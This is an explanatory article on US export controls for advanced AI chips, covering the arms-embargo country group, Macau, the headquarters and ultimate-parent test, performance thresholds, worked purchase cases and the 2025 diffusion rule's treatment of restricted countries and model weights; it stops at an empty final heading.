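# Arms-embargoed destinations and headquarters tests in US AI chip export controls

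## How US export rules decide who may buy an AI chip

The United States requires a government licence for almost any shipment of an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chip to Macau or to China, Russia, Iran or another country under a US arms embargo. A seller also needs a licence if the buyer is elsewhere, such as in Malaysia or Germany, but the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in one of those places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, at first presumed that it would refuse such applications. As of December 2026 it still does so for the most powerful chips, but since January it has judged some sales to China and Macau on their merits, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced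 Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to chips bound for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in any of the restricted places. It also repealed the "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. The older restrictions on embargoed countries and their companies remain in force.

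The stated reason for the controls is largely military. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS introduced the first of them in October 2022 after concluding that certain foreign military and intelligence services would use advanced AI for planning and logistics, faster decisions, autonomous military systems and mass surveillance. The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and "dual-use" goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. Most civilian goods can go to most places without a licence. Whether an AI chip needs one depends on whether the EAR cover it, how the control list classifies it, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. If it does need a licence, the export also depends on how BIS judges the application.

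### From the chip to the licence

An item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, if it originated there, or, in some circumstances, if a foreign factory made it with American technology or components. The last condition matters here because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips in question.

A chip remains under US jurisdiction wherever it goes. Sending it out of the United States is an export, sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its user or use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. A Malaysian data centre that sells its servers to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia is making an in-country transfer and needs a licence, just as an American exporter would.

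An exporter classifies an item using the Commerce Control List, which BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* describes as a list of the commodities, software and technology over which BIS has licensing authority. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Some products belong under other entries, often because they perform encryption. Sub-entries ending in ".z" cover the versions of these products that contain controlled chips, so a server with such chips is still subject to the chip rules even if it is classified as encryption equipment.

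Sellers normally classify their own chips, which gives them room to choose a classification that suits them. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened this step for manufacturers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, explains that chip factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a, the strictest category, and are meant for data centres. They can rebut the presumption in specified ways, but the November rule removed some of these for customers whose location or ultimate parent raises concern.

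Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. The EAR sort countries into groups. BIS describes group A as including members of the multilateral export control regimes, group D as including countries of proliferation concern and those under a US arms embargo, and group E as including countries that support terrorism or face a unilateral embargo. Group D has numbered columns, and a country can appear in several. According to Morrison Foerster, advanced chips need a licence for destinations in D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargo). Since 19 November 2026 they have also needed one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller meets reporting requirements.

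The licence requirement thus covers many more countries than the arms embargo, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. The D:5 countries differ from the others in that applications face a stricter review and the restriction also applies to companies headquartered there, even when they operate abroad.

That second feature is the headquarters test, which BIS introduced in 2023. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, restates that a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the buyer's chain of ownership.

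The headquarters test is separate from the Entity List, on which BIS names particular foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending that kind of restriction to the affiliates of listed companies. It soon suspended the rule, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. The suspension does little to help a Chinese company's subsidiary get AI chips, because the headquarters test applies whether or not the parent is on any list.

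Other requirements depend on what the item is for, and these commonly apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The EAR define the word broadly. It covers certainty, and it also covers awareness of a high probability that something is so or will become so. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate avoidance of them. A chip seller whose customer has one large tenant, from Beijing, cannot protect itself by declining to ask who the tenant is. The November 2026 rule relies on this definition for its control on data centres, and BIS expects sellers to investigate direct and indirect ownership by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. (That rule writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier ones wrote AI, in line with an executive order. The change of name does not alter which chips it covers.)

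BIS can still approve a sale that requires a licence. It reviews applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and publishes the review policy it will apply. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant shows a reason to grant the licence. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application without presuming the answer. Some sales have a presumption of approval, and others qualify for a licence exception, which lets the seller export without an individual application if the sale meets set conditions. BIS can change the licence requirement and the review policy separately. In January 2026, it relaxed the review of some sales to China but kept the licence requirement.

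### The arms-embargo list, Macau and Hong Kong

In August 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the EAR's table of country groups, listed 22 countries in Country Group D:5. Eight are in Asia and the Middle East: China, North Korea, Burma, Afghanistan, Iran, Iraq, Syria and Lebanon. Another eight are in Africa: Zimbabwe, Somalia, Sudan, South Sudan, Libya, Eritrea, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rest are Russia and Belarus in Europe, and Cuba, Haiti, Venezuela and Nicaragua in the Americas. Commentators on the diffusion rule called the D:5 countries and Macau "Tier 3".

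The State Department, not BIS, decides which countries are in D:5. Its list of embargoed destinations for the arms trade is in section 126.1 of a separate set of regulations, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Under a note to the BIS table, the State Department's list prevails wherever the two differ. The lawyers Duffy, Slack and Schroll point out in *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* that a change by the State Department therefore takes effect in D:5 at once, before BIS has edited its table. An exporter who consults only the BIS table can therefore get the wrong answer.

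The White House announced the end of the US arms embargo on Cambodia on 26 October 2025, and the State Department amended its list on 7 November. Cambodia remained marked as a D:5 country in the BIS table for almost three more months, though the mark had no legal effect, until BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) deleted it on 3 February. Cambodia stayed in D:1, so a seller still needs a licence to send advanced chips there. But a Cambodian company's branch in Germany, for example, no longer falls under the headquarters test, and applications for Cambodia itself get a more permissive review. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year across all kinds of goods, presumably because firms now think it worth applying.

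The State Department suspended Cyprus's embargoed status from October 2023. BIS's *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) explained that this effectively removed Cyprus from D:5, and the 2026 table does not list Cyprus anywhere in group D. BIS added Nicaragua to D:5 in 2024, after the State Department imposed an embargo on it. BIS cited human rights abuses and the Nicaraguan government's military and security cooperation.

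The list is an odd basis for chip controls. A country can appear in section 126.1 because of a United Nations Security Council embargo, according to the text FindLaw reproduces, and Somalia and Haiti are there for reasons unrelated to computing. Of the 22 countries listed, China is by far the largest potential market for AI chips. Several of the others face broader barriers. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are also in group E, the Treasury Department runs comprehensive embargoes on Cuba and Iran, and BIS has imposed stringent controls on Russia since February 2022. Relaxing the chip rules for China alone would not change the restrictions on these countries.

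Macau is a special administrative region of China, but the EAR treat it as a separate destination. Its row in the table has marks for national security, chemical and biological weapons, and missile technology, but none in D:5, so a rule that applied only to D:5 would not cover Macau. The first chip controls, in October 2022, applied to China but not Macau. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added Macau on 18 January that year. Since then the chip rules have used the phrase "Macau or Country Group D:5".

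The rules don't need to mention Hong Kong by name because BIS stopped treating it as a separate destination in December 2020. It is now part of China for US export control purposes, so a company headquartered in Hong Kong counts as headquartered in China.

### Which chips count as advanced

Entry 3A090 sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. BIS set the present thresholds in October 2023 in a second, much longer rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023. That rule and the Macau update share the main title *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

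TPP measures computing power. The basic step in running a neural network is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The control list counts how many trillions of these steps a chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak, a figure it calls MacTOPS, and computes:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations. TPP is therefore the advertised number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying by bit length makes different number formats comparable, since a chip can usually perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If the results differ between formats, the highest one is the chip's TPP.

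Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. It guards against buyers getting around the TPP limit by wiring together many small chips that each stay under it.

| Category | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
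| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls under 3A090.a if it has 300 square millimetres of silicon, because its density is then 6.7. At 500 square millimetres its density is 4, and it falls under 3A090.b. At 800 square millimetres its density is 2.5, and it falls under neither. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800, which exempts most gaming hardware. A third category, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside an AI processor.

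The .a and .b categories differ legally as well as in chip power. The headquarters test originally covered both under one provision of the EAR. According to the May 2026 guidance, the diffusion rule moved the test for .a chips to a different provision, and later doubts about whether the test was still in force applied only to .a chips.

The H200, a data-centre processor made by the American company Nvidia, is well inside 3A090.a. Nvidia lists the standard server version at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure includes the doubling in speed from "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros, which the control list excludes. Halving the figure to 1,979 and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The 16-bit figures give the same result. The H200's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.

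### Three cases

Three imaginary sales, each of 1,000 H200s, show what the rules do. All the chips go straight to the country where they will operate.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A company in Beijing | Its subsidiary in Singapore | A Singapore company with no Chinese parent |
| Location of the chips | China | Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent | Beijing | Beijing | Singapore |
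| User of the computing power | The Beijing company | The Singapore subsidiary | The Beijing company, as a paying customer |

Case A is the simplest. The destination is a D:5 country, and the seller needs a licence for that reason alone. The open issue is how BIS will review the application.

In case B the chips never enter China, and Malaysia is in none of the group D columns. Until November 2026, the seller needed a licence only because of the headquarters test. Malaysia is now on the list of destinations, so the seller would need a licence even without that test.

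Case C passes the headquarters test because neither the buyer nor its parent is Chinese. The Beijing company uses the chips' computing power remotely without owning them. For years this was lawful on its face. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. The November 2026 rule leaves the opinion partly in place but requires a licence for the chips themselves if the seller knows that a data centre will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. At least 758 H200s are needed to exceed that threshold. The thousand in case C total about 15.8 million TPP, so the seller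 now needs a licence because of the Beijing customer as well as the Malaysian destination.

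## From a China ban to a headquarters test, 2022 to 2024

The first chip controls, which BIS announced on 7 October 2022, would have stopped only case A. They required a licence to send advanced chips to China, and BIS added Macau the following January. The requirement depended on where the chips were going, so sellers had little reason to ask who owned the buyer. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could order chips for a data centre in Malaysia on the same terms as a Malaysian bank.

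Other parts of the 2022 rules had the same limit. The provision bringing foreign-made AI chips under the EAR applied only if the chips, or equipment containing them, were bound for China or Macau. A control on supercomputer parts applied only to supercomputers in those two places. The Entity List covered sales to a subsidiary abroad only if BIS had listed the subsidiary or a listed company was itself a party to the sale. The subsidiary needed a licence to forward the chips to China, but it could own them, run them and use them to train its parent's AI models as long as they stayed in Malaysia.

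In October 2023, BIS cited "credible open source reporting" that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and were accessing and operating data centres outside China that contained them. It also drew on public comments and the intelligence community in revising the controls. BIS named no company and gave no number of chips or sales, so the rule is poor evidence of how much buying went on. The 2022 text plainly allowed such purchases, however many there were. The evidence concerned only Chinese companies, but BIS wrote its new test to cover companies from every D:5 country.

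### What § 744.23(a)(3) required

BIS released the new rule on 17 October 2023, and it took effect a month later. Under § 744.23(a)(3)(i) of the EAR, a seller needed a licence to supply advanced chips to an entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," Macau or a D:5 country. BIS wanted to stop such companies from setting up servers in other countries to keep training their AI models. The example in the regulation is a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China.

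A Beijing company that runs servers in a leased building in Frankfurt meets the test through its own headquarters. A foreign branch does too, because it is legally part of the company that opened it. The subsidiary in case B is a separate company with its own office in Singapore, and it meets the test through its parent. The word "entity" is broad enough to include a university or a government agency. But the parent has to be a "company", so a Singapore firm that is managed there and owned personally by a Chinese citizen appears to fall outside the test.

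The provision applied to chips going to countries that had no licence requirement of their own. The same rule extended destination-based licensing beyond China and Macau to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. For destinations outside Macau and D:5, BIS presumed approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, in which case it presumed denial.

The test covered 3A090.a and 3A090.b chips, the computers that contain them, and the nine ".z" entries. A second paragraph dealt with chip-making technology developed by companies from restricted countries, and does not affect who may buy a finished chip. BIS created a licence exception for less sensitive chips, which covered 3A090.b chips and powerful chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, such as some gaming hardware. Sellers using it to supply a Chinese company's foreign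 subsidiary had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), dated 29 December, explained that BIS would consider the quantity, the user and the intended use, and could still require a licence application.

That exception was not available for the strongest data-centre chips, including the H200. BIS expected the October 2023 rule as a whole to produce about 3,000 notifications a year but only 200 licence applications, which suggests it did not expect many sellers to contest a presumption of denial.

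A seller needed a licence under the headquarters test only if it had "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, at the time of shipment that the chips were for such a buyer. A neighbouring paragraph is stricter, requiring a licence for some equipment going to a Chinese chip factory even if the seller does not know whether the factory makes advanced chips. The headquarters test has no such clause, so a seller that properly investigates a buyer's ownership and finds no link to a restricted country can ship without a licence under this provision.

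BIS partly explained what a proper investigation involves. In October 2023 it told commenters that it expected sellers to evaluate the information they received in the normal course of business. It confirmed that suitable checks under § 744.23 include reviewing public information, market data and customers' statements about end use. In April 2024 BIS added that exporters may not disregard knowledge that someone has structured a transaction to avoid a licence requirement. These remarks arose from questions about supercomputers and chip-making equipment, but the same knowledge standard applies to the headquarters test.

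The April 2024 document was mainly a list of corrections to the October rules. Three of them affected the test:

- BIS wrote the presumption of denial for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there, into § 744.23 itself. The October rule had stated it in § 742.6, which deals mainly with licences based on destination.
- It confirmed in § 744.23 that certain licence exceptions could overcome the test. These include the exception for less sensitive chips and narrow ones for purposes such as repairs and replacement parts.
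- It adopted case-by-case review for less sensitive chips when a seller does have to apply.

None of this made it easier for a Chinese subsidiary to buy a new H200.

### Two undefined terms

The headquarters test depends on the terms "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company", but BIS defined neither in the October 2023 rule. In the EAR, double quotation marks around a term show that it is defined in part 772, the glossary. The rule puts them around "knowledge", "technology" and "production", but not around either of the test's two terms.

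BIS knew that this might cause trouble, and in the same rule it asked for comments on the definition, on whether sellers could get the information they needed to assess a foreign company, and on any other factors that would help limit access to computing power. Its press release also invited suggestions on how to define the rules' key terms more precisely. But BIS used both terms without explaining them in its December 2023 answers, and it added no definition in its April 2024 corrections or its May 2026 guidance. The terms therefore remained undefined after the test moved to another section of the EAR in January 2025.

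BIS partly explained "headquartered" only once, in a reply to a comment about Americans who support foreign chip factories. It wrote that the term, as used in both of its October 2023 chip rules, "includes parent entities". This confirms that a subsidiary cannot avoid the controls by citing the location of its own head office. The reply does not explain how a seller should determine where a parent has its headquarters, or which shareholder is a parent.

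BIS published no checklist either, so exporters have to derive one from the wording. They should first establish where the buyer's senior managers run the business. They then need to trace the buyer's ownership up to a company with no parent and find out where that company's managers work. The place of incorporation is a good starting point because it shows which registers to search, but it doesn't establish where the headquarters is, since companies often register in places where they have no staff. Some registers don't publish shareholders' names, so exporters have to rely on annual reports, stock exchange filings and the customer's own answers.

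If the evidence conflicts, an exporter can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. Guessing is risky because the knowledge requirement, which protects a seller that does not know the facts, probably does not cover one that knows the buyer's managers are in Beijing but relies on its own definition of "headquartered".

Vague terms are harder to evade than a fixed ownership threshold, which a company can restructure itself to stay just under. But much of the burden falls on honest sellers. One commenter on the October 2022 rules warned that companies unsure of what the rules meant would refuse lawful sales out of caution. BIS did not accept that the rules were so complex, although it simplified some of them. The headquarters test added a new source of the same uncertainty.

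### Hard cases

Several large Chinese internet groups have a holding company registered in the Cayman Islands at the top. Suppose the directors and senior managers of one such company work in Beijing, and a subsidiary in Frankfurt orders H200s. The subsidiary's ultimate parent is the Cayman company. The group's main operating company in Beijing may be far larger, but it is not the ultimate parent because it is below the Cayman company in the chain of ownership. The result of the headquarters test therefore depends on where the Cayman company has its headquarters.

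In ordinary English, the group's headquarters is in Beijing. BIS did not write "incorporated in", and a test based on registration would have exempted many of the companies it was trying to reach. A seller should therefore treat the Frankfurt subsidiary as restricted. This is less clear if the group has really divided its management, for example with the chief executive and finance staff in Singapore and everyone else in Beijing.

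A company that moves its head office from Beijing to Singapore may fall outside the headquarters test, because the test applies at the time of each shipment. Section 744.23(a)(3) does not mention a company's past, the nationality of its founders or the location of most of its employees. If the old Beijing company remains the ultimate parent, the test still applies. If a Singapore company becomes the ultimate parent and the people who run the business work in Singapore, the test no longer applies on the ordinary meaning of the rule's words. A nominal office would not be enough, but BIS has not explained how much of the management has to move.

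Conversely, a Malaysian company might lawfully buy a thousand chips and then sell all its shares to a Chinese group. BIS interprets "transfer" broadly. In October 2023 it told a commenter that handing an item to another firm for repair or storage counts as a transfer, because that firm becomes a new user. BIS added that a technician's visit to the owner's site does not trigger the rule if the owner keeps possession and control. After a sale of shares, the same company still has the same chips in the same building. A seller would need a licence to send it more H200s, but the 2023 and 2024 rules do not make clear whether the takeover itself is a transfer.

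Joint ventures are difficult for a different reason. Suppose a Chinese company and a Malaysian company each own half of a data-centre business headquartered in Kuala Lumpur. The regulation refers to the "ultimate parent company" in the singular, which does not fit two equal owners well. If the Chinese partner does not count as the parent, the seller needs no licence under the test. If it does, the seller needs a licence, and BIS presumes denial. The seller has to decide which reading to follow before it ships. If the Chinese partner owned 60 per cent, the answer would be much clearer, because a majority owner would ordinarily count as a parent. If it owned 40 per cent and had the right to appoint the chief executive, the answer would again be uncertain.

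The review policy comes closer to an ownership threshold. In the April 2024 version, BIS presumes approval for users headquartered in the United States or in the partner countries of groups A:5 and A:6, unless they are "majority-owned" by an entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A joint venture headquartered in Germany and half-owned by a Chinese company would seem to qualify. But this policy covers all licences under § 744.23, including those for foreign companies' chip factories in China, so it is weak evidence of what "ultimate parent" means. BIS also did not explain whether it counts shares that a Beijing company holds indirectly, such as through a firm in Luxembourg.

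A Chinese investor with 20 per cent of a company is not normally its parent, and the test should not apply if the company and its other owners are all Malaysian. A 35 per cent holder is a harder case because it may control the company if thousands of small investors own the rest. By contrast, the suspended 2025 affiliates rule for the Entity List sets an explicit threshold of 50 per cent.

The closest guidance on minority shareholders also concerns the Entity List. A commenter asked whether a company on the list is a party to a sale between two other firms if it owns shares in one of them. BIS replied that the answer depends on the facts. Owning shares does not necessarily make the listed company a party, but it is one if the goods are ultimately for its use. The reply does not interpret the headquarters test, but it suggests that a seller whose customer has a Chinese minority investor should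 find out whether the investor will end up with the chips.

A seller needs a licence to send H200s to a German company's subsidiary in Shanghai because of the destination, even though the parent is German. BIS made a limited concession for the supply chain through a temporary general licence. Until the end of 2025, it allowed such subsidiaries to assemble, test and distribute advanced chips, as long as the final users and their parents were outside the restricted countries. Existing businesses in China could therefore keep handling the chips, but the licence did not let them use the chips in their own data centres.

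The case is harder if the Shanghai subsidiary orders chips for a data centre in Frankfurt. Read literally, the test treats a subsidiary with its own head office in Shanghai as "headquartered in" China, whoever owns it. But one of the December 2023 answers from BIS describes a firm as located in China and headquartered in the United States or a partner country. Although that answer was about chip-making equipment, it suggests that BIS distinguishes a group's headquarters from the place where one of its companies operates. The general licence for the supply chain makes the same distinction. Both are reasons to think the subsidiary would escape the test, though BIS has not confirmed this.

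The rule is even less clear if the Shanghai subsidiary owns a company in Singapore. That company's immediate parent is in China, but its ultimate parent is in Germany. The regulation mentions only the ultimate parent, so the Singapore company should be free to buy. Yet the reply that "headquartered" includes "parent entities" is not limited to ultimate parents. The text of the regulation should carry more weight than a remark in the accompanying explanation, but a cautious seller would ask BIS.

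### The three cases before and after November 2023

Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023, so the table's entries for the earlier period are for a hypothetical chip of similar power. All entries are for buyers that are not on the Entity List.

| | October 2022 rules | From 17 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: Beijing company, chips in China | Licence needed because of the destination | Licence still needed; presumption of denial |
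| Case B: Singapore subsidiary of the Beijing company, chips in Malaysia | No licence needed | Licence needed because of the ultimate parent; presumption of denial |
| Case C: Singapore company with no Chinese parent, chips in Malaysia, Beijing customer | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Case B is the sale the test was meant to stop, and it involves none of the difficulties above. The parent is headquartered in Beijing and owns the subsidiary outright, and the seller knows both facts.

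The answer in Case C did not change, even though BIS had cited Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres as a reason for acting. The Beijing company neither buys nor receives the chips. The answer would be different if the Singapore company were only a front and the chips were really for the Beijing company.

BIS knew about the omission. A commenter on the 2022 rules had pointed out that Chinese customers could send their computing work to machines in other countries, perhaps even in the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to respond. In the October 2023 rule, it asked cloud companies whether they could tell when a customer was developing a large AI model, and what further regulation would be workable.

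## What the January 2025 diffusion rule did to arms-embargoed countries

In January 2025 BIS's diffusion rule extended the licence requirement for the strongest AI chips, classified as 3A090.a, to every country. The buyer's location and ownership determined how hard it was to get a licence. BIS sorted countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States or 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy without an individual licence. Macau and the 23 countries then in D:5, which still included Cambodia, remained under strict treatment. Buyers in all other countries, such as Switzerland and Kenya, could get modest quantities under a licence exception and apply for more within a national quota.

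Lawyers soon called these groups Tiers 1, 2 and 3. The law firm Covington uses the labels throughout its summary of the rule, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes a "country-based tiering system". The regulation does not use the word "tier" for any of the three groups. It refers to the favoured countries by the number of the supplement that lists them, and to the most restricted ones by the older phrase about Macau and Country Group D:5. The only "Tier 3" in its text is "Computer Tier 3", an unrelated category from the reporting rules for computer exports.

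### "No changes", on a new legal basis

BIS wrote that it was making "no changes to the strict rules" on supplying these chips to Macau and D:5 countries. For a chip like the H200, the outcome was nearly unchanged, since a sale that faced a presumption of denial in 2024 would still have faced one, though on a different legal basis.

Before the diffusion rule, § 742.6 covered sales of both 3A090.a and 3A090.b chips to most group D destinations, and the headquarters test in § 744.23(a)(3) covered sales elsewhere. For 3A090.a chips, the rule added § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), which required a licence "to or within any destination worldwide". This made a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers outside China redundant, so BIS removed 3A090.a chips from § 744.23(a)(3). The weaker 3A090.b chips stayed under the 2023 arrangement, with the destination requirement now in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(B) and the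 headquarters test still in § 744.23.

For an H200, the headquarters test now mattered when BIS reviewed a licence application and when a seller wanted to use an exception. It no longer determined whether the seller needed a licence, because the worldwide requirement does not mention headquarters or parent companies. A seller could therefore no longer defend itself by saying it did not know who owned the buyer. Even if it had investigated properly and found no link to a restricted country, it needed a licence or an exception.

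The change also made the restriction on Chinese subsidiaries abroad depend on the worldwide requirement. If BIS abandoned that requirement and changed nothing else, § 744.23 would not cover a Chinese subsidiary's order for H200s, because the section no longer listed those chips. This led to the later dispute over whether the headquarters test had lapsed.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but sellers did not have to comply with its changes until 15 May. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the new exceptions and authorisations were available from publication so that companies able to move quickly could use them. Shortly before the May deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Between January and May, the 2024 text probably still bound sellers, including the headquarters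 test for 3A090.a chips, because the removal of those chips from § 744.23 was one of the postponed changes.

### How BIS would have reviewed an application

Under § 742.6(b)(10)(iii)(A)(1), BIS applied a presumption of denial to shipments to or within Macau and D:5 countries, and to shipments anywhere else if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in one of those places. The provision has no exceptions, even for small quantities, hospitals, universities or a German company's office in Shanghai. An applicant could try to rebut the presumption, but BIS did not list any facts that would be enough.

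The January 2025 text looks stricter than before on less sensitive chips. BIS had adopted case-by-case review for these chips in April 2024. The new paragraphs do not repeat that policy, and § 742.6(b)(10)(iv)(B) sets a presumption of denial for 3A090.b chips as well. BIS did not amend the separate review policy in § 744.23, so case-by-case review may have continued to apply to some orders by Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The explanation accompanying the rule does not address this.

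The rule's presumptions of denial and approval also overlap. The presumption of approval covers applications for shipments to the 19 favoured countries, or to entities with a headquarters or ultimate parent in one of them. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore falls under both presumptions, because its parent is in China but the chips are going to Germany. So does a German company's subsidiary in Shanghai, because its parent is in Germany but the chips are going to China. Covington summarises the two policies without reconciling them. The presumption of denial should prevail. Otherwise, any Chinese company could have obtained a presumption of approval by opening an office in Frankfurt, which would be hard to reconcile with BIS's statement that it was changing nothing for D:5.

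The rule also required anyone applying to export 3A090.a chips to submit a purchase order or equivalent contract, which could be conditional on approval, and to state the shipment's total TPP. Licences would generally last one year instead of four. These changes applied worldwide, but they added to the burden on sellers who already expected a refusal.

The harshest wording in the review policy was for the middle group of countries. Each had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 49,900 H200s. Once licences had used up that quota, BIS would apply a "policy of denial", which on its face leaves less room for approval than a presumption of denial. But buyers in these countries had other ways to get chips.

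### The exceptions and data-centre authorisations

Much of the diffusion rule sets out ways to export chips without applying for an individual licence. BIS offered three new licence exceptions and two kinds of "validated end user" status. Under the latter, BIS would vet a data-centre operator once, and sellers could then ship to that operator without further applications. All five options excluded Macau, the D:5 countries and companies based there.

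| Route | What it offered | How it kept out Macau, D:5 and their companies |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Authorization | Chips for buyers in the 19 favoured countries | Buyer, headquarters and ultimate parent all had to be in the 19 |
| Advanced Compute Manufacturing | Chips for private firms to develop, produce or store | Barred these destinations, buyers with a headquarters or parent there, and final customers there |
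| Low Processing Performance | Up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | Barred these destinations and buyers with a headquarters or parent there |
| Universal validated end user | Data centres in many countries under one approval | Operator had to be based in the 19; no sites in Macau or D:5 |
| National validated end user | Data centres in one country per approval, up to a cap | Companies based in Macau or D:5 could not apply; no sites there |

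Validated end users had to meet conditions that went well beyond the headquarters test. An operator and its parents and subsidiaries had to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence connected with Macau or a D:5 country. The operator had to report shareholdings and loans from companies based in those places, though if its shares traded mainly on an exchange in a favoured country, it could leave out investments below 1 per cent or $1 million, whichever was lower. It also had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a D:5 country could have unescorted access to the data centre. A Malaysian operator with a Chinese investor holding 20 per cent would normally pass the headquarters test but might well have failed these conditions.

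The 2023 exception for less sensitive chips still covered sales to Macau, D:5 countries and their companies. BIS now asked sellers for more information in their advance notice, including the chip's memory bandwidth and the size of any computing cluster it would join. Officials would check whether the user had ties to a military or intelligence organisation, and whether the chip exceeded 2,800 TPP or 1,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. BIS expected the new criteria to speed up its reviews and let it approve a larger share of notifications at the first stage. The rules for these chips may therefore have become slightly easier to satisfy.

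### Closed AI models

The diffusion rule also controlled the weights of AI models, which are the numerical values a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. BIS created a new control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations, and required a licence to send them anywhere in the world. The entry covered only closed models, whose weights the developer has not published.

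BIS saw the controls on chips and model weights as complementary. A company that could not get thousands of advanced chips could not train such a model, but denying it the chips would matter little if it could obtain the finished weights. Weights are also harder to contain than hardware, because a thief can copy them and send them abroad at once, and a single leak may be impossible to reverse.

The rule grouped countries differently for model weights than for chips. BIS applied a presumption of denial to any end user with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the 19 favoured countries, so Swiss and Chinese companies formally faced the same policy. The restrictions specific to Macau and D:5 countries mainly concerned where weights could be stored. Under a licence exception, a company from a favoured country could keep weights in a secure facility anywhere except Macau or a D:5 country,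 so an American developer could have stored its model in Brazil but not in Shanghai.

A second jurisdictional rule covered model weights produced abroad with controlled chips. Read literally, it applied even to a closed model that a Beijing company had trained in China on Nvidia processors. The company would have needed a US licence to send its own weights to its subsidiary in Singapore, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. BIS had no obvious way to enforce this against a company with no presence or assets within its reach.

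The control had several limits that benefited users in China:

- A Chinese company could download any published model. The entry also excluded closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one.
- The rule placed no new restriction on using a closed model through a developer's website or programming interface, where the weights stay on the developer's machines.
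- Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen normally counts as an export to that person's country. BIS waived this for permanent regular employees of companies based in the favoured countries, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could work with the weights.

A Chinese company's subsidiary in California could still rent American machines to train a large model. BIS told cloud providers to treat such a customer as a warning sign, because the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent. It told them to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply for one.

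### BIS's reasons, and how well they hold up

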